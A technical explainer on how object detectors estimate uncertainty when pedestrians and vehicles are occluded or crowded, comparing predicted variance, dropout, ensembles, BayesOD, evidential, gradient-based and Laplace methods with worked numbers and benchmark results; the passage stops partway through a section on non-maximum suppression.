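# Uncertainty in object detection and classification when objects are occluded or overlapping

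## What does an object detector report, and what changes when an object is partly hidden?

Object detection means finding and naming the objects in an image, or in the cloud of distance points that a lidar (a laser scanner) produces. Cars use it to find pedestrians and other vehicles, and robot arms use it to find the thing to pick up. A detector is a program, today nearly always a neural network trained on images that people have labelled. It outputs a list of detections, each with a box around the object, a class label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Occlusion, which occurs when something in front of an object hides part or all of it, can weaken the evidence for any of these.

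Suppose a pedestrian stands behind a parked car with only the head showing above the roof. A box around the whole person would be 100 pixels tall and 41 wide, and a box around the head would be 15 tall and 12 wide (invented but ordinary sizes). The detector returns a box, the label "pedestrian" and a score of 0.6. This score means a 60% chance of being right only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is correct.

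To decide whether a detection is correct, evaluators compare its box with an annotation, a box that a person drew on the same image beforehand. They usually measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical ones. In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, which covers over 47,300 street images from 31 European cities, Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) count a pedestrian as detected when the IoU exceeds 0.5. Each annotation can match only one detection. If several fit, the one with the highest score is matched and the rest are false positives. An annotation without a match is a missed object, or false negative.

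Precision is the share of detections that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that get a match. Both depend on the score below which the system discards detections. With a lower cut-off, the system finds more half-hidden people but also raises more false alarms. Researchers who study pedestrian detection mostly report the miss rate, which is one minus recall, as a geometric average over nine cut-offs that allow between 0.01 and 1 false positive per image. The best all-round detector that Braun and colleagues trained, a version of the widely used Faster R-CNN network, had an average miss rate of 8.1% for pedestrians who were less than 40% hidden and 33.9% for those 40% to 80% hidden.

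### Presence, class and extent

The score of 0.6 combines whether an object is there, what it is, and where it ends. In the example of the head above the car roof, something is clearly there. Its class is nearly certain, though the head could belong to a cyclist rather than a pedestrian. Where the object ends is uncertain, because the hidden feet could be anywhere within a fair range.

Detectors often compute presence, class and location separately at first. Kraus and Dietmayer (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection*, worked with YOLOv3, which computes several numbers for every candidate box: four for position and size, one "objectness" score for whether anything is there, and one score per class. An image of 1024 by 1920 pixels yields 120,960 candidate boxes. After filtering, a standard evaluation ranks the remaining boxes by a single confidence value each. Feng,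 Harakeh and colleagues (2020), in *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, separate uncertainty about the class (semantic) from uncertainty about the box (spatial), but do not separate presence from class.

Depending on the scene, an object's presence, class or extent may be uncertain. Posit (2018), a software company, gives the example of a mountain bike with only its front wheel, fork and head tube visible. An object is clearly present, but it looks much like a unicycle, so its class is uncertain. Its extent is uncertain too, because a mountain bike would continue for another metre. When a person stands in front of a bicycle, the box is easy to place, but it is harder to tell whether the person is a pedestrian or a rider. Kraus and Dietmayer saw their detector's class uncertainty rise in this situation. If only a scrap of dark cloth is visible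 between two parked vans, even the presence of an object is uncertain. A score of 0.6 could come from any of these scenes, but the difference matters when a car must decide whether to brake or a gripper must decide where to close.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Most vision research takes its terms for uncertainty from *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017). Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the observation itself and remains however much training data there is. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model, which more data would remove. In driving examples from Feng and colleagues, a distant object that returns only a few lidar points should produce high aleatoric uncertainty, and a kind of object absent from the training set should produce high epistemic uncertainty.

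By these definitions, occlusion in one fixed image is mainly aleatoric. Ten million more training images would give the detector a better estimate of how people's heights are distributed, but they would not show where this person's feet are. The essay *Bayesian Deep Learning for Safe AI* also classifies occlusion as aleatoric, because cameras can't see through objects. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, reports that researchers disagree about whether a model's built-in limits are aleatoric or epistemic. Uncertainty about the hidden feet is aleatoric even on the narrower view, which counts only uncertainty that no possible model could remove because the input lacks the necessary features.

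Another measurement can reduce the aleatoric uncertainty caused by occlusion, so the textbook term "irreducible" is misleading here. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, define aleatoric uncertainty through p(y | x), the distribution of the true answer y given the input x, which remains uncertain even for a perfect predictor. This definition assumes that the kind of input is fixed. In their example, two classes overlap along one measurement but separate completely when a second is added. For a partly hidden object, the second measurement could come from a camera a metre to the left, a radar, or a frame half a second later. If Z is that measurement, the average remaining uncertainty, H(Y | X, Z), is never larger than H(Y | X). Kendall and Gal wrote on their conference poster that increased sensor precision can explain aleatoric uncertainty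 away.

However, extra features reduce uncertainty only on average. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the working rule that more samples reduce epistemic uncertainty and more features per sample reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but it also notes that an extra feature can make a single case less certain. Its example is a flat that looks unsellable until the address shows that it is a Park Avenue penthouse. Similarly, a second camera might reveal a handlebar beside the hidden pedestrian and turn a confident "pedestrian" into an open choice between pedestrian and rider. The new prediction would be an improvement, even though its uncertainty is higher.

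In traffic, a pedestrian who is occluded in one video frame is often visible in another. Over 70% of pedestrians in the Caltech Pedestrian Dataset, an older set of driving videos, are occluded in at least one frame, according to an analysis cited in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022). But in *CityPersons*, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) found more than 60% of the pedestrians in the same dataset fully visible. The likeliest explanation for the difference is that most occlusion is temporary.

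Rare kinds of occlusion add epistemic uncertainty. In street scenes, parked cars usually hide the lower body, so a detector is trained on many examples of a head above a car roof. But Braun and colleagues found that people with hidden heads were rare in the training images and were among those missed. They also trained two detectors with the same settings, one only on people up to 40% hidden and the other on people up to 80% hidden. On test pedestrians who were 40% to 80% hidden, the first missed 50.8% and the second 34.2%. Miss rates measure errors, not uncertainty, but the 16.6-point difference was clearly due to the training data, not a limit of the images. The remaining 34.2% should not be read as the aleatoric floor, since detection was still improving with more data at the full size of the dataset.

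More data helps only if it is the right kind. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a toy problem. All training examples come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. In a second region, a hidden bit fixes the label. Examples from the first region never reveal the bit, but a single example from the second does if there is no label noise. If a small share η of the training examples comes from the second region, the number of examples needed grows like 1/η. Young's problem contains no images, so it applies to cameras only by analogy. Still, if one recorded pedestrian in ten thousand has a hidden head, another year of ordinary driving will add little useful data, while an afternoon spent staging such scenes may add a lot.

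### Occlusion, crowding, truncation and distance

The parked car is a different kind of object from the pedestrian, so its outline at least marks where the pedestrian's visible part ends. Overlap between objects of the same class is harder because the pixels covering a hidden pedestrian in a crowd belong to another pedestrian. A detector can be confident that it has found pedestrians and still miscount them. For *DiL*, a study of scenes that defeat detectors, Giloni, Hofman and colleagues built test images of both kinds of overlap, including a person under a large hat and an orange behind other oranges. Crowding varies greatly between datasets. The training images in CityPersons, a dataset drawn mostly from German cities, show an average of 7 people each, compared with 0.8 for KITTI, an older driving benchmark recorded in a single city. Good results on KITTI are therefore weak evidence of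 how well a detector handles crowds.

Truncation means that the edge of the image cuts the object off. Nothing blocks the object itself, so a neighbouring camera, or the same camera turned, would show the rest. A small or distant object may be fully visible but cover too few pixels, or return too few lidar points, for a detector to find or classify it reliably. Moving closer or using a finer sensor helps, but changing the viewing angle does little. The detector that Braun and colleagues trained missed 17.1% of lightly hidden people between 30 and 60 pixels tall, about twice its miss rate for lightly hidden people in general and half its rate for heavily hidden people.

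### Which box, and how much is hidden

Annotators can draw a tight box around the visible part of an object, or a full-extent box (also called an amodal box) around the whole object, including the hidden part. KITTI's boxes cover the full extent, according to Zhang and colleagues, and CityPersons supplies both kinds. To make a full-extent box for a pedestrian in CityPersons, the annotator draws a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, and software turns the line into a box whose width is 0.41 times its height. The visible box comes from an existing pixel-by-pixel outline of the person. For the full-extent boxes in EuroCity Persons, annotators estimated the hidden part.

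The choice of box determines which detections count as correct. A visible box lies inside the full-extent box, so its IoU with that box is the visible area divided by the full area. For the head above the roof, this is 180 / 4,100, or about 0.04. Scored against the full-extent box, a detector that outlined the head perfectly would have one false positive and one missed object. To match that box, it would have to predict a height that the pixels don't show.

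An IoU threshold of 0.5 allows large errors in box height. If a detector places the top and sides of a pedestrian's box correctly but makes it 60 pixels tall instead of 100, the IoU is 0.6 and the benchmark counts the detection as correct. Braun and colleagues convert pixel height into distance by assuming that a person is 1.7 metres tall. A car that used this method would place the pedestrian at 1.67 times the true distance.

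The annotated box around a partly hidden object is itself partly a guess. The EuroCity Persons annotators had to place box sides to within two pixels, and three other people relabelled 1,000 unoccluded pedestrians as a check. The check did not measure how much people disagree about the position of hidden feet, and that disagreement limits how exact any detector trained or scored on such boxes can be.

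The EuroCity Persons annotators judged by eye how much of each object was hidden and chose one of four grades. Braun and colleagues list these as none, 10–40%, 40–80% and over 80%; Kraus and Dietmayer, who used the labels, list them as none, 11–40%, 41–80% and over 80%. In CityPersons, the hidden share is calculated from the areas of the visible and full boxes. The formula that Zhang and colleagues print for the "occlusion ratio" is visible area divided by full area, which gives the visible fraction, but their limits only make sense for one minus that number. The usual CityPersons test subsets, as *Semantic Head Enhanced Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd* (2019) describes them, are "reasonable", with less than 35% hidden, and "heavy", with 35% to 80% hidden. KITTI reports results under easy, moderate and hard settings. In the Multispectral Pedestrian Dataset, the dividing line is at about half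 the body, according to *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (2022). Because each dataset has a different threshold for "heavily occluded", miss rates from different datasets can't be compared directly.

The heavily hidden subsets of CityPersons and EuroCity Persons both stop at 80% hidden. The pedestrian behind the parked car is about 96% hidden, measured by the ratio of boxes, so the 33.9% miss rate quoted earlier doesn't cover this case. Braun and colleagues left such people out of their training samples too. A percentage also doesn't show which part is hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) addresses this with an extension of EuroCity Persons that marks 17 body points, each with its own occlusion status, on 194,909 pedestrians.

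### Four errors

Missing evidence turns into four kinds of mistake.

- The class is wrong. When Braun and colleagues began to count riders detected as pedestrians as errors, the miss rate of their baseline detector rose from 9.4% to 11.0%. Teaching it a separate rider class brought the figure back to 10.3%.
- The box is misplaced. It stops at the car roof, or runs down to feet that are somewhere else. In the same study mistakes of location, duplicate boxes included, made up roughly 40% to 60% of false positives, depending on the cut-off.
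- Two objects merge into one box. If two pedestrians of 41 by 100 pixels overlap by 20 pixels, a box around both has an IoU of 0.66 with each, so it matches one of them and the other counts as missed. If they stand side by side without overlapping, the IoU is exactly 0.5 and the box matches neither. Where annotators could not tell people in a group apart, they drew a single "ignore region" around them, and a merged box there costs the detector nothing, so benchmarks undercount this error.
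- The object is missed. Too little of it shows, or the detector does find it and then loses it in non-maximum suppression, the clean-up step that deletes a box which overlaps a higher-scoring one too much. The first three errors leave a detection that can carry a warning. A missed object leaves none, and Giloni and colleagues point out that uncertainty methods which work on the final detections have nothing to score when the network never proposed the object.

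## How is uncertainty about a detection computed?

A standard detector doesn't estimate how far off the edges of a box might be. Researchers get this estimate in two ways. Some train the network to output a spread along with each prediction. Others disturb something, such as the network's weights or the object's colours, and measure how much the detection changes. The choice matters for hidden objects because a detection can stay the same under every disturbance even when the image doesn't show where part of the object is, such as a pedestrian's feet.

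### Predicted box variance

To predict box variance, designers add one output per box coordinate, so that the network gives a position and a variance σ² for each. Annotators can't label a variance, since they record where an edge is and not how hard it was to place. The network has to learn it through the loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down. If e is the error in one coordinate, the loss is

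e² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

where log is the natural logarithm. The first term shrinks as the variance grows, so a large stated spread excuses a large error. The second term grows with the variance, so the network can't excuse itself everywhere.

Suppose the lower edge of a box is 20 pixels off. With a standard deviation of 20, the loss is 400/800 + log 20 = 3.50. With a standard deviation of 5 it is 400/50 + log 5 = 9.61, and with 80 it is 4.41. Understating the spread fourfold therefore raises the loss much more than overstating it fourfold. The loss is smallest when the variance σ² equals the squared error e², because its slope with respect to σ², (σ² − e²) / (2σ⁴), is negative below that point and positive above it.

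The network cannot measure its error on a new image, so it estimates the error from what it learned on similar training images. Suppose a car hides a person's feet, and in similar training examples the predicted position of the feet is off by 10 pixels half the time and 30 pixels the other half. The best variance to predict is then the average squared error, 500, which is a standard deviation of about 22 pixels. This spread is the aleatoric uncertainty about the position of the feet.

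Estimating aleatoric uncertainty about an object's class requires no extra output. Detectors already use the softmax function to turn their raw outputs into class probabilities, and Feng and colleagues point out that these probabilities capture this uncertainty if the network is trained with the usual classification loss. Some designs also predict a variance for the raw outputs and draw random samples from the resulting distribution.

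Predicted variance needs only a single pass through the network, so it takes the least computation of the methods that give a usable spread. It has two weaknesses relevant to occluded objects. First, the loss corrects the box position in proportion to e/σ², where e is the position error and σ is the predicted standard deviation. The correction for a 20-pixel error is therefore 16 times smaller when σ is 20 pixels than when it is 5. He and Wang (2019), in *Deep Mixture Density Network for Probabilistic Object Detection*, think this helps training because ambiguous boxes have less influence on the network. But the detector also learns least about position from the objects it finds hardest, including hidden ones. Second, the variance is itself a network output, so it isn't guaranteed to be right on kinds of images that were absent from training.

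### More than one plausible outline

A single Gaussian has one peak, so it fits poorly when a partly hidden object could end in either of two places. Suppose a wall hides the lower part of a person who is equally likely to be standing, with a box 100 pixels tall, or sitting, with a box 60 pixels tall. Within each posture, the height varies by about 4 pixels. The best single Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 20 pixels and peaks at 80 pixels, a height that almost never occurs.

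He and Wang replace the single Gaussian with a mixture, p(x) = Σ φᵢ N(μᵢ, Σᵢ). Each component i is centred on a complete box μᵢ and has a covariance matrix Σᵢ for the spread around it and a weight φᵢ. The weights add up to 1. In the example, two components at 60 and 100 pixels, each with a weight of one half, would lower the average loss from about 3.5 to about 2.6, leaving out a constant that both losses share.

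The covariance matrix also shows how the errors in different edges are correlated. If a car's roof is further left than the network predicted, its hidden side probably is too. The simpler methods treat these errors as independent, which Feng and colleagues consider a poor assumption for occluded objects in particular.

He and Wang tested the parts of their model separately on CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowd photographs with about 23 people per image and full-extent boxes. They measured average precision, which summarizes precision over the whole range of recall. The unmodified Faster R-CNN reached 85.0%, and a single Gaussian with independent edges 86.2%. A mixture of eight such Gaussians reached 87.8%, a single Gaussian with a covariance matrix linking the edges 88.3%, and the full model, with eight components and covariances, 88.9%. Linking the edges therefore helped slightly more than allowing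 several outlines, and one component was enough for most of the improvement. Results got worse with more than 16 components.

The gain was much larger for heavily hidden objects than for fully visible ones. On VehicleOcclusion, where software pastes other objects over vehicles, average precision rose from 73.6% to 74.4% for unobstructed vehicles and from 23.0% to 38.6% for vehicles 60% to 80% hidden. These figures measure the accuracy of the boxes. The only evidence that the predicted variance grows for hidden edges is a few example images.

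A controller that needs a single box has to derive it from the mixture. He and Wang either average the components, which in the example gives the 80-pixel person again, or take the component with the largest weight. Always taking the largest was unstable, and average precision fell to 33.45% in one test. Taking the largest only when its weight exceeded the next by more than 0.4, and averaging otherwise, was barely better than always averaging, with 88.9% against 88.8% for the full model on CrowdHuman. The weights alone are evidently a weak guide to which box is right, so a planner would do better to keep all the plausible boxes.

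He and Wang measured 10.2 frames per second for the full model and 11.1 for the baseline, but they discard the outputs that produce the covariance matrix before running the full model. That is sensible if the aim is a better bounding box, but a system that needs the uncertainty has to keep those outputs and spend the extra time computing them.

### Dropout and ensembles

Predicted variance covers only aleatoric uncertainty. The usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty is how much the prediction would change if training had produced a slightly different network.

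Monte Carlo dropout gets these different networks from a single one. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of the network's units at each step. If the designer leaves it on after training, every pass over the same image gives a slightly different result, and 10 to 50 passes give a sample. A deep ensemble consists of several networks, usually five, with the same design but different random starting weights and a different order of training images. The memory it needs and the computation needed to train and run it grow in proportion to the number of networks.

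The total variance of a box coordinate is the sum of an epistemic part, which is the variance of the predicted positions across passes, and an aleatoric part, which is the average of the predicted variances. Suppose a person's feet are hidden, and four passes place them at rows 90, 100, 100 and 110, each with a standard deviation of 20 pixels. The variance of the positions is 50 and the average predicted variance is 400, so the total is 450, which gives a standard deviation of about 21 pixels. Nearly all of this variance is aleatoric and comes from the feet being hidden.

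For the class, the first step is to average the class probabilities over the passes. Entropy then measures how undecided the average is:

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy is 0 bits when one class has probability 1, and 1 bit for an even choice between two classes. Mutual information is the entropy of an ensemble's average prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions, and it measures how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement among the members. Two ensembles with the same average prediction have the same entropy for that average but can differ in mutual information.

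| Probabilities for pedestrian / rider | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both members give 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| One gives 100/0, the other 0/100 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A head above a car roof belongs in the top row if the training set contained many such heads. Every well-trained network should split its probability between pedestrian and rider, so the networks agree and mutual information stays near zero. A system that flags only high mutual information would miss this detection. An unfamiliar view, such as legs without a visible head, would ideally fall in the bottom row, with each network extrapolating differently. To catch both cases, a system has to flag detections by total entropy and use mutual information only to decide whether more training data is likely to help.

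Dropout does not always improve a detector's uncertainty estimates. In *BayesOD*, Harakeh, Smart and Waslander (2019) tested how well box uncertainty separates correct from incorrect detections on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. They measured the error rate at the best uncertainty threshold, where 50% is chance. The error rate was 35.9% with only the dropout spread and 29.0% with only the predicted variance. Adding the dropout spread to the predicted variance raised the error rate slightly, to 30.2%. Harakeh and colleagues caution that this may not hold for other ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty.

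### Matching boxes from different passes

Before averaging, the software must match the boxes that belong to the same object, since one pass may return 14 boxes and the next 15, in a different order. A common procedure runs NMS on each pass, pools the surviving boxes and groups them one at a time. Each box joins an existing group if its IoU with that group is high enough, and otherwise starts a new one. According to Feng and colleagues, this simple rule gave better uncertainty estimates in earlier tests than the Hungarian algorithm, which searches for the best overall pairing.

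In a crowd, the grouping rule can merge two people into one detection. Take two pedestrians of equal height, each 41 pixels wide, with one 12 pixels to the right of the other. Their boxes have an IoU of 29/53, or 0.55. If NMS uses a threshold of 0.5, each pass keeps only the higher-scoring box, and dropout can change which one that is. Grouping at 0.5, the threshold that Harakeh and colleagues use, then puts both people's boxes in one group. If each person's box survives half the time, the group's horizontal position has a standard deviation of 6 pixels, even if every box is perfect. The output is a single pedestrian with a slightly uncertain position, and class uncertainty doesn't reveal the error because every box in the group is classified as a pedestrian.

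A stricter threshold causes the opposite error, splitting one person's boxes into separate groups. Feng and colleagues group at an IoU of 0.9, which keeps people apart unless they stand within about 2 pixels of each other. But if three passes give the same half-hidden person heights of 100, 88 and 75 pixels, no two of these boxes reach an IoU of 0.9. They form three groups of one box each, with no spread within any group. The grouping therefore hides the variation in the boxes that vary most from pass to pass.

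Some detectors avoid grouping by comparing outputs from the same anchor, one of a grid of starting boxes that stay in the same place on the image in every pass. This can also fail in dense crowds, because an anchor that covers parts of two people can produce a box for one of them in one pass and for the other in the next. The arithmetic shows how these failures arise, but not how often they happen in real crowds.

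### Using the boxes that suppression deletes

The overlapping candidate boxes that NMS deletes are alternative estimates of an object's location, so they can be used to compute uncertainty. The simplest way is to group the candidates and take the spread of each group as the box variance, which needs only one pass through the detector and no retraining.

BayesOD goes further and combines the group into a single estimate. Each candidate has a box and a predicted covariance, and BayesOD treats the candidates as separate measurements of the same object. A candidate with a small variance counts for more, and the inverse variances add up:

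1/σ²_combined = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σ_M²

The class probabilities are combined too, by drawing 30 random labels from each candidate's probabilities and adding up the counts.

On COCO, the error rate in judging detections by BayesOD's box uncertainty was 30.2% at the best threshold, compared with 40.4% for the best of four earlier methods. When Harakeh and colleagues went back to deleting overlapping candidate boxes instead of combining them, and changed nothing else, the error rate rose to 43.2%. So most of the benefit came from combining the boxes.

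The formula assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, which is doubtful for a hidden object. Four candidates with a standard deviation of 20 pixels combine into one with 10 pixels, and sixteen combine into one with 5. But all sixteen come from the same image, in which the feet are hidden. If they share a 20-pixel error, the combined estimate is still off by 20 pixels, but its computed standard deviation is only 5. This is the case that received a penalty of 9.61 in the first example. Crowds add another problem, because a group can include candidates that belong to a neighbour.

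### Eight methods on one detector

Frame rates from different papers aren't comparable, because the detectors and graphics cards differ. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by adding eight methods to the same detector, RetinaNet, and training and testing them all on BDD100K, a large driving dataset. Accuracy in the table is average precision averaged over seven classes of road user. Box loss is the variance loss plus a constant, measured on test images. Lower box loss is better. The dropout versions use 10 passes, and the ensembles use five networks.

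| Method | Average precision (%) | Box loss | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified detector | 28.62 | none | 22.01 |
| Predicted variance | 28.54 | 15.27 | 14.97 |
| Predicted variance with dropout | 27.51 | 15.36 | 2.61 |
| Ensemble, merged before NMS | 29.23 | 15.24 | 6.06 |
| Ensemble, merged after NMS | 29.18 | 15.23 | 3.35 |
| BayesOD | 28.65 | 13.06 | 9.75 |
| BayesOD with dropout | 27.60 | 13.03 | 2.21 |
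| Spread of overlapping candidates only | 26.90 | 2,421.67 | 15.21 |
| Spread of dropout passes only | 28.10 | 2,806.52 | 2.45 |

The two methods at the bottom predict no variance and rely entirely on how much the boxes differ. Their losses are more than 150 times as high. An average in the thousands means at least some errors were dozens of times larger than the stated standard deviation. The strict grouping threshold of 0.9 probably contributes to these high losses, since it admits only boxes that nearly coincide. Harakeh and colleagues give another reason for the dropout version, which is that NMS removes most of the information before the software measures the spread.

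Adding dropout cut the frame rate by more than three quarters and lowered accuracy by about a point, without meaningfully improving box loss. The ensembles were the most accurate detectors, but their box loss was almost the same as that of a single network with predicted variance. These results may understate the value of repeated passes, because the test images came from the same dataset as the training images, and epistemic uncertainty should matter most on images that differ from that dataset. On familiar kinds of scene, however, the evidence favours predicted variance, with or without BayesOD, over repeated passes.

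### Evidential outputs

Evidential learning is meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single pass through the network. The network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, rather than one set. *EvCenterNet* (Nallapareddy, Sirohi and colleagues, 2023) adds this to CenterNet, a detector that predicts, for every image position and every class, whether an object of that class has its centre there.

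For each such decision, the network outputs two numbers, α₁ and α₂, which are never below 1 and work like counts of evidence for "no centre" and "centre". With S = α₁ + α₂, the probability of a centre is α₂/S and the uncertainty is 2/S. If both counts are 1, the probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1, because there is no evidence either way. If both are 50, the probability is still 0.5 but the uncertainty is only 0.02, because the network has plenty of evidence, split evenly between the two.

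Ordinary occlusion could well produce the second result, a probability of 0.5 with strong evidence. If the training set contains many scraps of dark cloth between parked vans, and half of them belonged to people, that output is correct. So evidential uncertainty, like mutual information, doesn't capture this ambiguity, and a system that relied on it would also need to check the probability.

The box's width and height each have four outputs: the predicted size γ and three parameters, v, α and β, that describe the spread. The expected noise variance is β/(α − 1). Dividing it by v, which works like a number of observations, gives the squared uncertainty about the predicted size. If the expected noise variance is 400 square pixels, the uncertainty is 20 pixels when v is 1 and 5 pixels when v is 16.

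Learning how much evidence to report is difficult because annotations don't include that number. Training therefore adds a penalty, |error| × (2v + α), which lowers the evidence where the network was wrong. The designer sets the strength of this penalty by hand, so the scale of the uncertainty depends partly on that choice. Training is also difficult because almost no image position is the centre of an object. Giving extra weight to the few that are raised average precision for cars at KITTI's medium setting from 76.4% to 87.3%.

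Nallapareddy and colleagues compared their evidential version of CenterNet with plain CenterNet, dropout (five passes) and an ensemble of five networks on KITTI. For pedestrians at the hard setting, which includes smaller and more heavily hidden people, average precision was 52.5% for plain CenterNet, 49.8% with dropout, 56.5% for the ensemble and 58.0% for the evidential version. The evidential version ran at 18.7 frames per second, close to plain CenterNet's 20.6, while dropout and the ensemble ran at just over 4. The ensemble had the best-calibrated scores, with an average gap between score and observed frequency of 1.7 percentage points, against 4.5 for the evidential version and 5.8 for plain CenterNet.

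### Gradient-based scores

Training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in the weights that would reduce the loss. The gradient is usually small when a prediction is correct. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues, 2021) uses the gradient's size to measure uncertainty after training, when no annotation is available.

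One method treats a detection as if it were the annotation. It computes the loss between this detection and the candidate boxes for the same object, ignoring all other objects, then computes the gradient of that loss for the last layers of the network, without changing any weights. It keeps six numbers from each gradient, such as its length and its largest entry, which makes 36 numbers per box for the YOLOv3 detector. A small separate model, trained on detections known to be right or wrong, turns these numbers into a probability that the box is correct.

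On COCO, the detector's own score separated correct from incorrect YOLOv3 detections with an AUROC of 0.838. Gradient-based measures reached 0.881, and dropout with 30 passes reached 0.896. Combining both with measures of how the overlapping candidates differ raised the AUROC to 0.916. On KITTI, the gradient-based measures did slightly better than dropout (0.980 against 0.976). The combination did best throughout, so the methods evidently detect partly different mistakes.

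The KITTI test images contained 1,152 pedestrians. Missing no more than 50 of them meant accepting about 1,200 false positives with the detector's own score, 600 to 700 with gradients or dropout, and about 450 with the combination. But when misses and false positives counted equally, the detector's own score was still the best choice, with about 350 errors in total. Some of the other methods' advantage may also come from the extra model, which, unlike the detector's own score, was trained on labelled examples of right and wrong detections.

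Riedlinger and colleagues describe the gradient as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but this is debatable for the class prediction. With the usual classification loss and two classes, the gradient at the network's class outputs has a length of 0.71 when the probabilities are 50/50 and 0.014 when they are 99/1. It largely reflects how undecided the network is, whatever the reason. This helps with occlusion, since a person's head that could belong to a pedestrian or a rider should produce a large gradient. However, a confident mistake tends to produce a small one.

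Computing the gradients takes about as many arithmetic operations as dropout in the last layers. However, the software has to compute them for one box at a time, about 100 times per image in these experiments, whereas dropout passes can run in parallel.

### Recolouring the object

*ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sahu, Sural and colleagues, 2025) estimates uncertainty by altering the image, without changing the network. The method shifts the hue, saturation or brightness of each detected object, runs the detector again and measures how much the score and box vary. These shifts don't change what the object is, so a reliable detection should hardly change.

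They tested this on 1,484 street images with YOLOv8. The box height varied about 11 times as much for false positives as for correct detections, and the score about 4 times as much. At a score cut-off of 0.25, discarding the unstable detections removed 32% of the false positives and 5% of the correct ones. Discarding unstable detections also allowed a much lower cut-off. At 0.01, with a looser limit on instability, the detector found 4,156 real objects with 908 false positives. At the usual cut-off of 0.25, with no limit on instability, it found 3,349 real objects with 938 false positives.

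The second result matters for occlusion because it suggests a way to recover objects that would otherwise be discarded for their low scores. However, Sahu and colleagues chose the relative weight of score and box variation by searching on the same test images, so the figures probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. Tuning also can't supply missing information, because recolouring a person's coat doesn't reveal their hidden feet. A detector that always places the feet at the average height will do so in every colour, so a stable detection may just be a consistent guess. The method ran at 5 frames per second with the largest version of YOLOv8.

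### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation estimates epistemic uncertainty without changing the trained weights, which is useful to a carmaker that has already tested and approved a detector and may not want to retrain it. The method measures how far each weight could move before the training loss got noticeably worse. If the loss is flat around the trained value, many other values would have fitted the training data about equally well, so the weight is uncertain. The more sharply the loss curves, the less uncertain the weight is. The result is a Gaussian around the trained weights with covariance Σ_θ, which engineers compute once, in advance.

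For a new scene, the software has to convert uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about the boxes. The covariance of the outputs is J Σ_θ Jᵀ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each weight and Σ_θ is the covariance of the weights. Computing J exactly takes one backward pass through the network for every output number. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, used a lidar detector that describes each box with nine numbers and found 97 boxes per scene on average, so computing J exactly would take about 875 backward passes per scene.

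A faster approximation of the Laplace estimate shifts all the weights slightly in a random direction drawn from the Gaussian, runs the detector and records how every box moves. Ten such runs give an estimate for all boxes at once. This took 542 milliseconds per scene, compared with 10,636 for the exact calculation and 525 for ten dropout passes. Dropout measures the spread around the average of its passes, whereas the Laplace estimate applies to the box that the approved detector outputs.

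The estimates themselves are less convincing. Zhang and colleagues count a box as uncertain if its uncertainty is above average, and they report that their method marked 40% of the inaccurate boxes as uncertain, against 14% for the exact calculation and 9% for dropout. But a method can raise this percentage by marking more boxes. They also report that 92% of the boxes their method marked as certain were accurate, and that 62% of all boxes were either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. Combined with the 40%, these figures imply that the method marked about 36% of all boxes as uncertain. Marking that many at random would have caught about 36% of the inaccurate boxes, so 40% is only slightly better than chance. By the same arithmetic, dropout marked about 6% of all boxes and caught 9% of the inaccurate ones, which is a better ratio but leaves 91% of the inaccurate boxes unmarked.

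The result also depends heavily on the size of the nudge. The method marked 40% of inaccurate boxes with a nudge of 10⁻⁷ and 1% with a nudge of 10⁻³. Zhang and colleagues prefer the smaller nudge because it should bring the estimate closer to the exact calculation, but the exact calculation marked 14%. Rounding may partly explain the discrepancy, because networks commonly run in arithmetic that keeps about seven significant digits, and a change of 10⁻⁷ can be lost at that precision.

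Like mutual information, the Laplace estimate covers only uncertainty about the model's weights, so it leaves out the uncertainty caused by a pedestrian's hidden feet when the pedestrian is of a familiar kind. It also adds the variances of each box's position, size, direction and speed into a single number. A parked car whose speed is uncertain can therefore get the same value as a half-hidden one whose length is uncertain, though a planner would treat them differently. The estimate takes 542 milliseconds per scene, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 7.5 metres.

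## Why are overlapping objects lost or merged?

All these estimates describe boxes that the detector outputs, but in a crowd it can output a single box for two people. One cause is non-maximum suppression (NMS), which deletes surplus boxes using only their coordinates, labels and scores. From these alone, a second box on one person can be indistinguishable from a box on someone standing close behind.

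### How suppression works

Bodla, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Soft-NMS*, describe the standard procedure, which runs separately for each class:

1. Move the highest-scoring candidate box to the output.
2. Delete every remaining candidate whose IoU with that box exceeds a fixed limit.
3. Repeat until no candidates remain.

Because each class has its own list, a parked car can't delete the pedestrian behind it. Another pedestrian can.

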